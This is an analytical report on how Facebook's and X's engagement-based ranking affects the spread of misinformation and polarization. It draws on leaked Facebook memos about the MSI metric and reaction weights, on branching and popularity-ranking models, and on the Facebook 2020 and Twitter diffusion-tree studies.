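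In a May 2018 presentation, a Facebook employee argued that feed ranking had weakened the meaning of "friend." The employee reasoned that because the feed hides posts from people whose interests a user doesn't share, accepting a friend request has almost no downside, so users build up long lists of people they barely know, and bad content can spread further through those lists. Cameron and colleagues note that other employees disagreed in the comments. No measurement is reported to support the argument, but it fits the memo's finding about distant acquaintances.

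### Complaints from BuzzFeed and political parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were spreading the most. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were performing poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

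BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. One popular post is also not enough evidence that the new ranking was responsible, since a similar list might have started the same argument in 2017. But Facebook's staff took the complaint seriously and looked for the pattern elsewhere. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks, and that data on 13 other popular publishers and sites showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, and some subjects attract both readers and angry people regardless of the ranking.

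Outside evidence on the change was mixed. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021) found that it had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. But the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, far more than BuzzFeed or ABC News, so the change did not reward every partisan publisher.

Political parties complained too. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

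The parties were describing their own conduct, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them. Still, their accounts suggest that feed ranking can lead parties to write more attacks. An amplification ratio would largely miss this effect, because the additional attacks appear in the chronological feed as well as the ranked one.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, added that polarization was falling in some countries where Facebook use had risen. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the meaningful social interactions (MSI) change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations between family and friends.

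Stone and Pietsch are right that a change made in 2018 can't explain divisions that grew in the 1990s. But most of the staff warnings were narrower, about which posts Facebook was rewarding and how publishers and parties responded. Evidence about long-term polarization doesn't address those warnings. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing them when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to catch them.

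### Five likes for an angry face

Since 2017, before MSI, Facebook had been counting each reaction emoji as five likes. It reasoned that because choosing an emoji took an extra step, it showed that a post had made more of an impression. "Angry" counted as much as "love". According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Zuckerberg even encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although pressing it would bring them more posts like it.

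In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions to be "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality political news, toxic political posts and health misinformation, including posts against vaccines. Staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions that year, but managers rejected the idea of treating some emotions differently from others. The weights came down in stages, here in likes:

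| Period | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The Cato Institute objected to the Washington Post's emphasis on anger because users chose "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", giving "love" far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. A 2020 document supports this, listing 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points per reaction, anger would supply less than 2% of the points from those three buttons.

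That average is a poor guide to the posts that worried the data scientists, however. A post with 2,000 angry reactions and 1,000 likes would get 91% of its reaction points from the angry reactions. A weight can therefore have a large effect on posts about vaccines even if it has almost none on family photographs.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active. This is some of the best evidence in the documents because it describes what happened when Facebook changed the ranking, but the press reports don't say how large the drops were. In the same round of changes, Facebook also raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, so some of the improvement may be due to those changes.

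Facebook staff considered public relations as well as scientific findings when choosing a weight for the "angry" reaction. In a July 2020 proposal, they described discussing with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Changing the weights also mattered because Facebook's other safeguard, lowering the scores of suspect posts, could fail. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

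### The Big Levers test

In spring 2020 Facebook cut back the downstream credit for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". According to Haugen's complaint, internal teams projected that removing the MSI model would reduce misinformation by 30–50%. This forecast comes from a lawyer's filing and a summary of it, so it deserves less weight than the results on the angry reaction.

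Amnesty International concludes from the leaked documents that Zuckerberg may have personally stopped such measures in high-risk countries like Ethiopia to protect MSI. The Journal instead reports that Facebook was already making changes in Ethiopia and Myanmar, and that Zuckerberg resisted extending them more widely.

Facebook did plan to test stronger measures in what it called at-risk countries. At the end of 2019 it had sorted the world's countries into tiers for protection around elections, with Brazil, India and the United States at the top, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. An internal post announcing Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes three measures for times of crisis:

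- A reshare speed limit would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
- A depth demotion would show people fewer posts that had already gone through two or more reshares.
- The third measure would remove the downstream credit from all posts, instead of only those about civic matters and health.

These measures were attractive because none of them requires anyone to judge whether a post is true, and fact-checkers and automatic classifiers covered many of these countries poorly. The software that identified civic posts missed many of them there, so a change limited to civic posts would miss the same ones. Staff also thought a general limit on virality would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts.

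The test was to run for a month in most of the top-tier at-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three test conditions would share 3% of the experiment's population, and another 1% would be a control group. Staff would compare inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content" and growth metrics, including MSI and session counts, to learn which measure or combination of measures worked best. If each condition tested only one measure, though, the design could not have shown how the measures worked together.

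Reshares pose another difficulty if the percentages refer to users, as they usually do. Suppose Daniel is in a test group and Ruth is in the control group. If Daniel never sees the water story, he can't pass it on to Ruth, so her feed improves too. The difference between the groups would then understate the effect the measure could have across a whole country.

The post includes no results because the test had not yet run. It describes earlier work on each measure as having "proven effects" but only links to the evidence. In the comments, a colleague pointed out that the linked data on reshare depth covered only the United States and asked whether the pattern held elsewhere. The reply, which included no figures, was that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found this effective against inflammatory content.

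### After MSI

Facebook began to dilute its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric within months of its launch. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September they had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

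In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the change as one of a series that lowered the ranking of news and of posts about elections and social issues.

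Data that Meta released to researchers allow a partial check that doesn't depend on the leaks. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) analysed 130,448 widely shared news links in the United States. They estimated that each additional share was associated with 70.8 more views in the last quarter of 2017, just before MSI, and 70.1 more in the second quarter of 2019. These estimates don't show that MSI made each share of a news link spread much further. However, they cover only links, and Facebook was showing fewer publishers' posts at the same time, which could have hidden an increase.

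The figure then fell to 45.6 in the third quarter of 2020. By then Facebook had reduced the downstream credit for civic posts, which would be expected to lower the figure. But the US presidential election was approaching, and Giglietto and Marino attribute the fall to Facebook's response to politically sensitive events. Their quarterly data cannot separate the effects of different ranking changes.

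## Mathematical models and simulations of ranking and resharing

Researchers can use a mathematical model to separate the effects of different ranking changes, because they can alter one rule and hold everything else constant. The results depend on how they assume people behave. A model can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient to spread false or divisive posts, but researchers have to measure the size of the effect on a live platform.

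### How a small change in ranking lengthens a chain

The simplest model of resharing is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for the early stages of an outbreak. Suppose Facebook shows each reshare of the water story to 20 of the sharer's friends, and 4% of them reshare it. Each reshare then leads to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 more on average. Daniel's reshare leads to 0.8 others, those lead to another 0.64, and so on. The expected number of sharers, including Daniel, is:

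1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

Now suppose Facebook ranks reshares a little higher, so that 24 friends see each one. Each reshare then leads to 24 × 0.04 = 0.96 more on average, and the expected number of sharers is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. The expected number of views rises from 5 × 20 = 100 to 25 × 24 = 600. Showing each reshare to a fifth more people gives the story six times as many views. With 25 friends, each reshare would lead to one more on average, and the formula would no longer give a finite answer. A real chain would still stop once it ran out of people who had not seen the story.

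The same change does much less for a post that people are less likely to reshare. If only 2% of viewers reshare the school concert post, an increase from 20 friends to 24 raises its expected number of sharers from 1.67 to 1.92, or about 15%. A ranking change that treats all posts alike can therefore help the most shareable posts most. If false stories are more shareable than true ones, they will gain more, even though the software does not favour false stories.

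Raising the chance of a reshare from 4% to 4.8% would have the same effect on the number of sharers as raising the audience from 20 friends to 24, so the length of a chain isn't enough to tell whether the ranking or the story itself was responsible. Chains also vary a lot around the average. With 20 friends, 44% of chains end with the first sharer, and with 24 friends, 38% do. Most of the increase comes from a small number of very long chains, which a test on a few hundred posts could easily miss.

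These numbers are based on the assumptions that every reshare reaches the same number of friends, that every friend is equally likely to pass the story on, and that no two sharers have friends in common. The last assumption matters a lot because Daniel's friends often know each other. If a quarter of each audience of 24 had already seen the story and ignored it the second time, only 18 people would be new to it. Each reshare would then lead to 0.72 more, and the expected number of sharers would be 3.6 instead of 25. Interest in a story also fades with time, but seeing it from several friends might make someone more likely to believe and share it.

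### When the most active users have extreme views

The branching model takes the size of each audience as given. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models how users' reactions change the ranking, which then changes what later users read.

In the model, a platform lists news items about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' views fall on both sides of the truth and are less common farther from it. Users arrive one at a time and can tell from a headline which side an item takes, but not how extreme it is. Most prefer items from their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, users may like or share it if its view is close to theirs, and those with more extreme views are more likely to do so.

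A click adds 1 point to an item's popularity. A click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η points, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to likes and shares. The platform sorts the list by popularity before the next user arrives. Leaving aside the effect of the ranking itself, an item's expected popularity is roughly proportional to:

1 + η × h

Here h is the number of likes and shares an item gets per click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate item gets 0.05 per click and an extreme one gets 0.2. If η is 0, the two items are equally popular. If η is 10, the extreme item is twice as popular (3 against 1.5), and if η is 100, it is 3.5 times as popular (21 against 6). The extreme item then moves up the list, where people who would never share it are more likely to click on it.

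The researchers measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on. In their simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased this distance from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarization, which they measure as the distance between what the two sides click on, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so platforms that want more of it have a reason to choose a high η. To counter this, the researchers propose taxing platforms on each like and share.

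The results reverse if people with moderate views are just as likely to like and share as everyone else. Raising η then cuts misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarization from 1.8 to 1.3, because most users are close to the truth and their likes push accurate items up. In this model, therefore, rewarding engagement causes harm only if the most active users also have the most extreme views. Germano and colleagues cite data on over 10 million US Facebook users that support this assumption for political news, where shares cluster at the ideological extremes, but not for sport and entertainment.

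Another assumption is that the truth lies in the middle, so an extreme item is inaccurate. This seems reasonable for only some questions. The researchers consider a case where the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides. People with accurate views then count as extreme and share more, so a higher η can reduce misinformation. The model also fits the water story poorly, because whether the council hid a failed test has little to do with left and right.

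The model does not include friends or relatives. All users see the same list, and their likes affect what strangers see by changing the ranking. Popularity ranking can therefore spread extreme material to people who would not have chosen it, even if nobody they know shares it.

### Surveys from around Facebook's 2018 change

Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's adoption of MSI in January 2018 as an increase in η, because MSI gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. If their model describes Facebook well, the political views of people exposed to the change should have become more extreme relative to other people's.

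For Italy, the researchers used 26,558 responses to surveys by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. The surveys did not ask about Facebook, so they compared people who used the internet as a main source for forming political opinions with people who did not. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. The difference was statistically significant from the third month.

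The US data are better in one respect, because the Pew Research Center had asked people which social media they used. The researchers compared Facebook users with users of other platforms in six surveys between 2016 and 2019. The share calling themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative", which was 19% before the change, rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others. One of the four estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standards. Only three of the surveys were done before the change, so it is hard to tell whether the groups had already been diverging.

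The Italian surveys also measured affective polarization. The paper's text puts the increase at around 0.9 standard deviations, which would be very large, but the figures in its table give about 0.12 (0.067 divided by 0.57), which is a small effect.

The surveys fit the model's prediction about polarization, but other explanations are possible. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to it differently from people who watch television. Leaving out January to March made the estimates for political position slightly larger, which makes the campaign a less likely explanation but does not rule out the election's aftermath. MSI also changed other things besides η, since it favoured comments and close friends. Neither survey measured misinformation, so these data do not test the model's other main prediction.

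### Adding personalization

Germano and colleagues also tried giving each political side its own list, in which clicks from the other side counted for less. This increased polarization but had little effect on misinformation, because each side mostly swapped the other side's items for items from its own side that were just as far from the truth.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model on real people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. The test was not independent, because Germano and Gómez are among the co-authors. The team first showed 432 US residents lists of ten articles about the same event, in random order, from outlets across the political spectrum. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants clicked on one article and said whether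 they would like or share it.

Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, so the top article was about twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one. Participants with strong political views liked or shared about half of the articles they read, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. This supports the assumption that people with extreme views are more active, but the difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' model, where someone exactly in the centre never likes or shares anything.

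The team then recruited 1,534 people and showed them lists that changed as participants clicked. In one version, everyone saw the same list and only clicks affected the ranking. In the other, the left, centre and right each had a separate list based only on their own group's activity, and a like or share added 100 times as much popularity as a click. In the second version, participants on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist articles. Clicking by participants in the centre did not change significantly. Articles from the extreme right had an average rank of 7.7 in the shared list and 3.2 in the list for the right.

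The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of personalization from that of rewarding likes and shares. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately in simulations based on the first group's behaviour, and personalization had the larger effect, particularly on polarization. Both settings in the experiment were at the top of their range, so the 20% figure is a poor estimate of the effect of a milder ranking. Each topic and version had only three separate lists, and participants influenced later ones who used the same list, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 1,534 independent people. The team measured what people clicked on but did not test whether their opinions changed.

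### Likes that stand in for replies

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* tests whether X's summed score helps unreliable sources by letting likes make up for a lack of replies. It classifies likes and reposts as fast reactions, because they take one click, and replies and quotes as slow reactions, because people have to write something.

A summed score would help unreliable sources only if they attracted relatively more fast reactions. To check, the researchers took 40 million posts about the 2024 US election and labelled about 2% of them by whether they linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources (low-credibility) or to mainstream news outlets (high-credibility). Among posts with the same total engagement, the share of replies among all replies, reposts and quotes was 33.0% for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. The average low-credibility post had 1.6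 replies and 3.7 reposts, compared with 2.1 and 3.2 for a high-credibility post. Both had about eight likes.

The researchers then built a small version of Twitter's 2023 ranker and trained it on the election posts. The model predicted four reactions to each of 2,500 posts of each kind, and a scoring rule combined the predictions into a score. The simulation gave each post views in proportion to its score, then drew reactions at random based on those views. The researchers compared several scoring rules and kept everything else the same.

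As a check, the paper compares simulated views with real ones for 18,884 labelled posts. Low-credibility posts averaged 0.37 times as many views as high-credibility posts in the simulation and 0.33 times as many on X. The paper describes its aim as narrowing a gap in how far the two kinds of content spread, but unreliable sources were already well behind, so "narrowing" here means moving even more views away from them. The simulation shows that a summed score can give unreliable sources more views than some other rules would. It does not show misinformation spreading faster than accurate news, despite the paper's title.

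Changing the weights did little to help. The researchers tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% of them moved views towards low-credibility posts. Ignoring likes and reposts had only 6.9% of the effect of the best alternative rule. Putting all the weight on quotes had 74.6% of that effect, but it changed the order of posts so much that a platform would be unlikely to adopt it. X's August 2026 weights made no statistically significant difference.

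The alternative rule adds a gate, which multiplies a post's summed score by a number between 0 and 1. This number is low if the post is unlikely to attract replies and quotes. Suppose two posts each score 1.5, but the first gets 1.3 of that from predicted replies and quotes while the second gets 0.7. With the threshold at 1, the gate multiplies the first score by 0.65 and the second by 0.35, giving about 0.97 and 0.53, so the first post now ranks above the second.

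In relative terms, the share of views going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0% with that threshold and by 8.1% with a threshold of 2. Together with the gains for high-credibility posts, these changes imply that the share fell from about 44% to about 42% and 40%, respectively. The improvement is modest, but the gate hardly changed the top of the ranking and did not reduce expected engagement.

The comparison with re-weighting may also make the gate look better than it is. The simulation sets each post's views by comparing its score with the median score. Because the gate lowers the median, posts that pass the gate gain extra views, which widens the difference between the two kinds of post. The 5.0% and 8.1% figures avoid this problem because they hold total views constant.

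In this simulation, each post gets its views from its score, and reposts don't show it to anyone new. In the branching example, a fifth more viewers per reshare led to six times as many views. Because the simulation leaves out that process, the gate could have a larger effect on a platform where it slowed long chains of reposts, or a smaller one if friends' reposts spread the same posts anyway.

### When the replies are angry

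The gate acts against unreliable sources but does not seem to single out false claims. When the researchers had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the gate lowered misleading posts no more than others and, if anything, slightly less. Similarly, 805 posts that Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks, had marked as misleading relied less on fast reactions than comparable posts without notes. Perhaps people reply to false claims to correct or argue about them, which would help such posts pass the gate.

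The gate could also favour posts that attract angry replies. The researchers offer some evidence against this, since posts with angry or disgusted wording attracted slightly more reposts relative to replies. But they did not measure the tone of the replies, and even a politely worded post about immigration could attract hundreds of furious ones.

In the 2023 scoring example, the calm post scored 0.084, including 0.054 from predicted replies, and the provocative post scored 0.2225, including 0.2025 from predicted replies. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 and a steepness suited to these small scores would multiply the calm post's score by 0.28 and the provocative post's by 0.89. The provocative post's score would then be about eight times the calm post's, up from 2.6 times. A rule that requires replies could therefore reduce the reach of unreliable websites while making feeds more hostile.

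This possibility is worth taking seriously because Facebook's MSI gave long comments far more points than likes, and publishers and political parties complained that it rewarded arguments. A platform could try to count only civil replies, but it would need software to judge their tone. The gate would then lose some of its appeal, since it otherwise works without anyone judging what a post or reply says.

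### Simulating a chronological feed

Pisani and colleagues used retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what would have happened if Twitter had shown users a chronological feed. They assumed each user would see only accounts they had retweeted the month before, and would see more from accounts that posted more often. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user per month, although it rose in about a third of the simulations. In every simulation where all users switched to the chronological feed, people spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of politicians and outlets overlapped more.

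In the simulations, people's attention became more diverse when they could see only accounts they had already retweeted. According to the fitted model, Twitter's ranking had mostly shown people accounts that were popular with similar users. Without that ranking, they saw more of the other accounts they had already retweeted. Even when only a tenth of users switched to the restricted feed, the separation between audiences fell in 86% of simulations. Simulated videos and prompts that discouraged people from sharing misinformation had almost no effect on this separation.

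The model tends to make audiences look more separate than they were, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. Users in the model also can't retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before, so they can't discover new accounts through friends' reshares, as people can in a real chronological feed.

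## Sharing records and surveys: who passes content on and who receives it

Sharing records show how far real posts travelled without having to assume how people share, as models do. The largest set of records covers Facebook around the 2020 US presidential election. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, reconstructed diffusion trees for all of the roughly 1.02 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 1, 2020 and February 1, 2021. More than 110 million users posted or reshared them, according to Reissman, in *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*.

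Meta's staff worked on the study with outside academics. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, and two of them had the final say over the paper. Meta could ask for changes only to protect private information or meet its legal obligations. The academics still depended on Meta for the data, and Meta declined to give them details of its emergency measures around the election.

According to the researchers, Facebook's feed at the time contained only advertisements and posts from a user's friends, followed accounts, Pages and groups. Facebook has since added many recommended posts from strangers, so the study describes a feed that relied much more on social ties than today's does.

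### Long, narrow chains

Most posts hardly spread. Only 12.1 million posts, or 1.2%, reached 100 reshares, but these "large trees" drew 54.5% of all views. To protect users' privacy, Meta gave the academics details of individual trees only for this group.

The researchers counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's partner fact-checkers had rated it false, or if it matched one they had. About 114,000 large trees met this definition. One was a block of text with no link that claimed Kamala Harris supported abortion up to the moment of birth. It drew 468,000 reshares. Fact-checkers never reviewed most posts, so the actual number of false posts was probably higher.

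The table gives the medians for large trees. Depth is the number of steps from the original post to the most distant reshare, and breadth is the largest number of reshares at any one step.

| Median | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshares | 247 | 214 | 215 |
| Depth | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth | 53 | 134 | 125 |
| Structural virality | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two points in the tree. If nine people reshare the water story directly from the Page, the figure is 1.8. If they reshare it in a chain, each from the person before, it is 3.7.

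False posts therefore spread through longer and narrower chains. They also gained reshares more slowly than other posts, although González-Bailón and colleagues found that they moved away from the original poster about twice as fast. The typical false post had slightly more reshares than the typical post, but far fewer false posts drew very large numbers of reshares, so false posts averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all large trees.

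Most of this difference in shape comes from who posted first. Pages started more than half of all large trees, but ordinary users started 89% of the false ones. A Page can have any number of followers, and the average was about 18,000. Facebook caps a user's friends at 5,000, and the median user had 273. A false post by someone like Daniel therefore needs many reshares, each to a small audience, to reach as many people as a popular Page reaches with a single post.

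User posts of all kinds had a median depth of 9, close to the 11 for misinformation. A regression that controls for account type, tree size and several other factors implies that false posts were only about 20% deeper than others. The water story, which starts on a Page, would be one of the less common cases.

González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules explain why so much misinformation came from users. If fact-checkers rated two of a Page's posts false or altered within 90 days, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. Groups faced the same penalty after three such posts. Facebook had no such standing rule for individual users until 2021, so they could keep posting false claims with less risk to their reach. This explanation is plausible, but the rule did not change during the study, so the researchers could not compare results before and after a change. They suggest checking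 whether the long chains disappeared once Facebook extended the rule to users.

### Views of Pages' and users' posts

A chain's length doesn't show how many people saw the post, because most people read without resharing. Of the large trees that Pages started, 24.4% reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those that users started. The percentages that reached a million views were nearly the same, at 1.8% for Pages and 1.9% for users.

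False posts from Pages were also more likely than users' false posts to reach 100,000 views (10.6% compared with 2.7%). But users posted so many more of them that their false posts drew the most views in total on any given day. Before October 9, a false tree averaged about 49,000 views if a user had started it and 115,000 if a Page had. These averages imply that users' posts would have drawn nearly four-fifths of the views even if Pages had started all the other false trees.

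The claim that content spreads through friends is therefore much more accurate for fact-checked falsehoods on Facebook in 2020 than for content in general, which spread mainly from Pages. The role of family is harder to check because the researchers could not see who was connected to whom, so they could not tell a sister from a former colleague or a stranger who follows the user's public posts.

The way researchers define misinformation can reverse this result. González-Bailón and colleagues also tried labelling sources instead of posts, counting a Page, group or website as untrustworthy once fact-checkers had rated two of its posts or links false. About 16,000 of the 114,000 false trees came from such a source, and users had started only 3% of those. Researchers who rated only sources would have missed most of the false posts and concluded that ordinary users rarely started them.

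### Before and after the election

Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election, which staff called "break the glass." One slowed posts that were spreading unusually fast, and another lowered the ranking of users who had recently posted several falsehoods identified by fact-checkers. The researchers pieced together a timeline from public reports and leaks, then divided the study into periods of stronger and weaker moderation. The table shows the average number of reshares per large tree.

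| Period | Moderation | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8 | Weaker | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| October 9 to December 10 | Stronger | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| December 11 to 31 | Weaker | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 2021 | Stronger | 534 | 645 | 798 |

Sharing trees for false content shrank by 36% when the first emergency period began, while those for political content shrank by 8% and all trees by 2%. They grew again when Facebook relaxed the emergency measures in December. The January figures are less reliable because data collection ended while some trees were still growing.

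The number of trees changed even more. Between July 1 and December 1, the number of new large trees fell by about 30% overall, 70% for political posts and 90% for misinformation. Views of large misinformation trees fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after, dropped again later in November, and rose in December.

Moderation is a reasonable explanation for the decline, since Americans were unlikely to lose interest in politics as the election approached. But the decline began in July, months before the main emergency measures, and the researchers suspect that Facebook had also made changes it did not disclose. Changes in the fact-checkers' work could also have affected the count, since a post counted as misinformation only if it matched one they had rated false. No group of users was exempt from the measures, so the records can't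 show how much of the decline Facebook caused.

### Why false news looked faster on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of this subject, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examined about 126,000 diffusion trees, which it calls cascades, from Twitter's launch in 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people had tweeted or retweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. Twitter funded the study and supplied the data. The researchers found the stories by searching for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then tracing the tweets that people were replying to.

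True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 successive retweets. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of cascades of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. These figures count people who tweeted or retweeted a story, because the data didn't include people who only saw it.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true ones, so better connections do not explain the result. Removing automated accounts did not change it. The result also did not seem to depend on which stories fact-checkers had chosen, because the pattern was nearly identical in a second sample of 13,240 cascades that students checked themselves.

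Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after allowing for the original tweeter's followers, activity and account age. They suggest novelty as one reason. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* found that false rumours on Twitter also spread for longer, about 150 hours on average compared with 72 for true ones.

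The two platforms differ in ways that could explain part of the disagreement. Twitter did not limit how many followers an account could have, so any user could broadcast as widely as a Facebook Page. Most of the Twitter data also come from years before platforms took much action against misinformation, whereas Facebook was lowering the ranking of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Twitter's data linked each retweet only to the original tweet, so researchers had to infer the steps in between, while Facebook recorded which copy of a post each person had reshared.

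The studies also differ in what they compared false posts with. Vosoughi and colleagues used stories that fact-checkers had found true. González-Bailón and colleagues mainly used all large trees, very few of which fact-checkers had rated. Many of the unrated ones were probably popular Page posts about sport, celebrities or recipes, which fact-checkers have little reason to check.

This choice can change the result even on one platform. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* found that misleading articles spread deeper than mainstream news but reached a smaller audience overall. That is closer to the Facebook result than to Vosoughi and colleagues', although the data came from Twitter. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which found little difference in depth between true and false rumours,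 and more shares for the true ones. They considered it inconclusive because it was small and predated the growth of false news after 2013.

### Comparing trees of the same size

Large sharing cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander therefore reanalysed true and false news on Twitter, comparing only cascades of equal size. The differences in shape between true and false news almost disappeared. If a true story and a false story had each reached 100 people, the pattern of retweets would have been little help in telling them apart.

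Juul and Ugander concluded that false news spreads in much the same way as true news but is more "infectious", meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. In the branching model, a slightly higher chance of resharing is enough to produce much longer chains. Size does not explain every difference, however, because the chains for videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after Juul and Ugander matched them by size.

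González-Bailón and colleagues also matched trees by size, and on Facebook the difference remained. Trees of false content had an average depth of 12.1, compared with 7.2 for trees of all kinds. This comparison is again with ordinary posts, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the Twitter reanalysis.

González-Bailón and colleagues provide a closer equivalent in their supplement, which compares the trees of false posts with about 2,200 large trees from posts that fact-checkers had rated true. Both groups had a median depth of 11. When the groups were matched by size, the true posts spread slightly deeper, averaging 12.0 steps compared with 11.2 for the false posts.

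When researchers compare similar things, the results from the two platforms are fairly consistent, since fact-checked true and false posts form trees of much the same shape on both. Long, narrow chains may be typical of the claims that fact-checkers choose to check, such as a startling post by an ordinary user, whether or not those claims are true. The Facebook evidence for this is limited because fact-checkers rated so few posts true, and those few are unlikely to be typical of accurate posts.

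The studies' results still differ on whether true or false content spreads more widely. On Twitter, false stories reached more people than true ones. On Facebook, the true posts averaged 1,626 reshares and the false ones 682, although the median was higher for false posts (247, compared with 187). Facebook's demotion of false posts could have produced this pattern by limiting the spread of the biggest false posts early.

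These results bear on proposals to slow posts that have been shared along long chains of people, such as the depth demotion that Facebook planned to test. Ugander argued in Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) that flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. Judging from the Facebook data, a limit on depth would probably affect false posts more than ordinary ones, but it would also affect true posts of the same kind. For example, an accurate warning about the town's water might travel from neighbour to neighbour just as the false one did.

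### Ranking and choice in the same record

Like Facebook's internal study of reshare chains, these records can't separate the effect of ranking from people's own choices, though the dates of the Twitter study help a little. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, so ranking can't explain why false stories spread further during most of the period studied. People seem to have favoured false news without help from a ranked feed. This is consistent with engagement-based ranking adding to an existing preference, but it doesn't show how much ranking adds.

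The records also simplify how people influence each other. Ruth may see the story from three friends before she reshares it, but the tree links her only to the friend whose copy she clicked on. If she copies the text into a new post, that post starts a separate tree. Daniel might also convince her over dinner that the story is true, which no platform would record.

### A few people do most of the sharing

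The Facebook trees do not identify individual users, so González-Bailón and colleagues used a separate panel of people who had agreed to share their data. They estimate that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. The panel did not represent all US users, but weighting it to match the population did not change the pattern.

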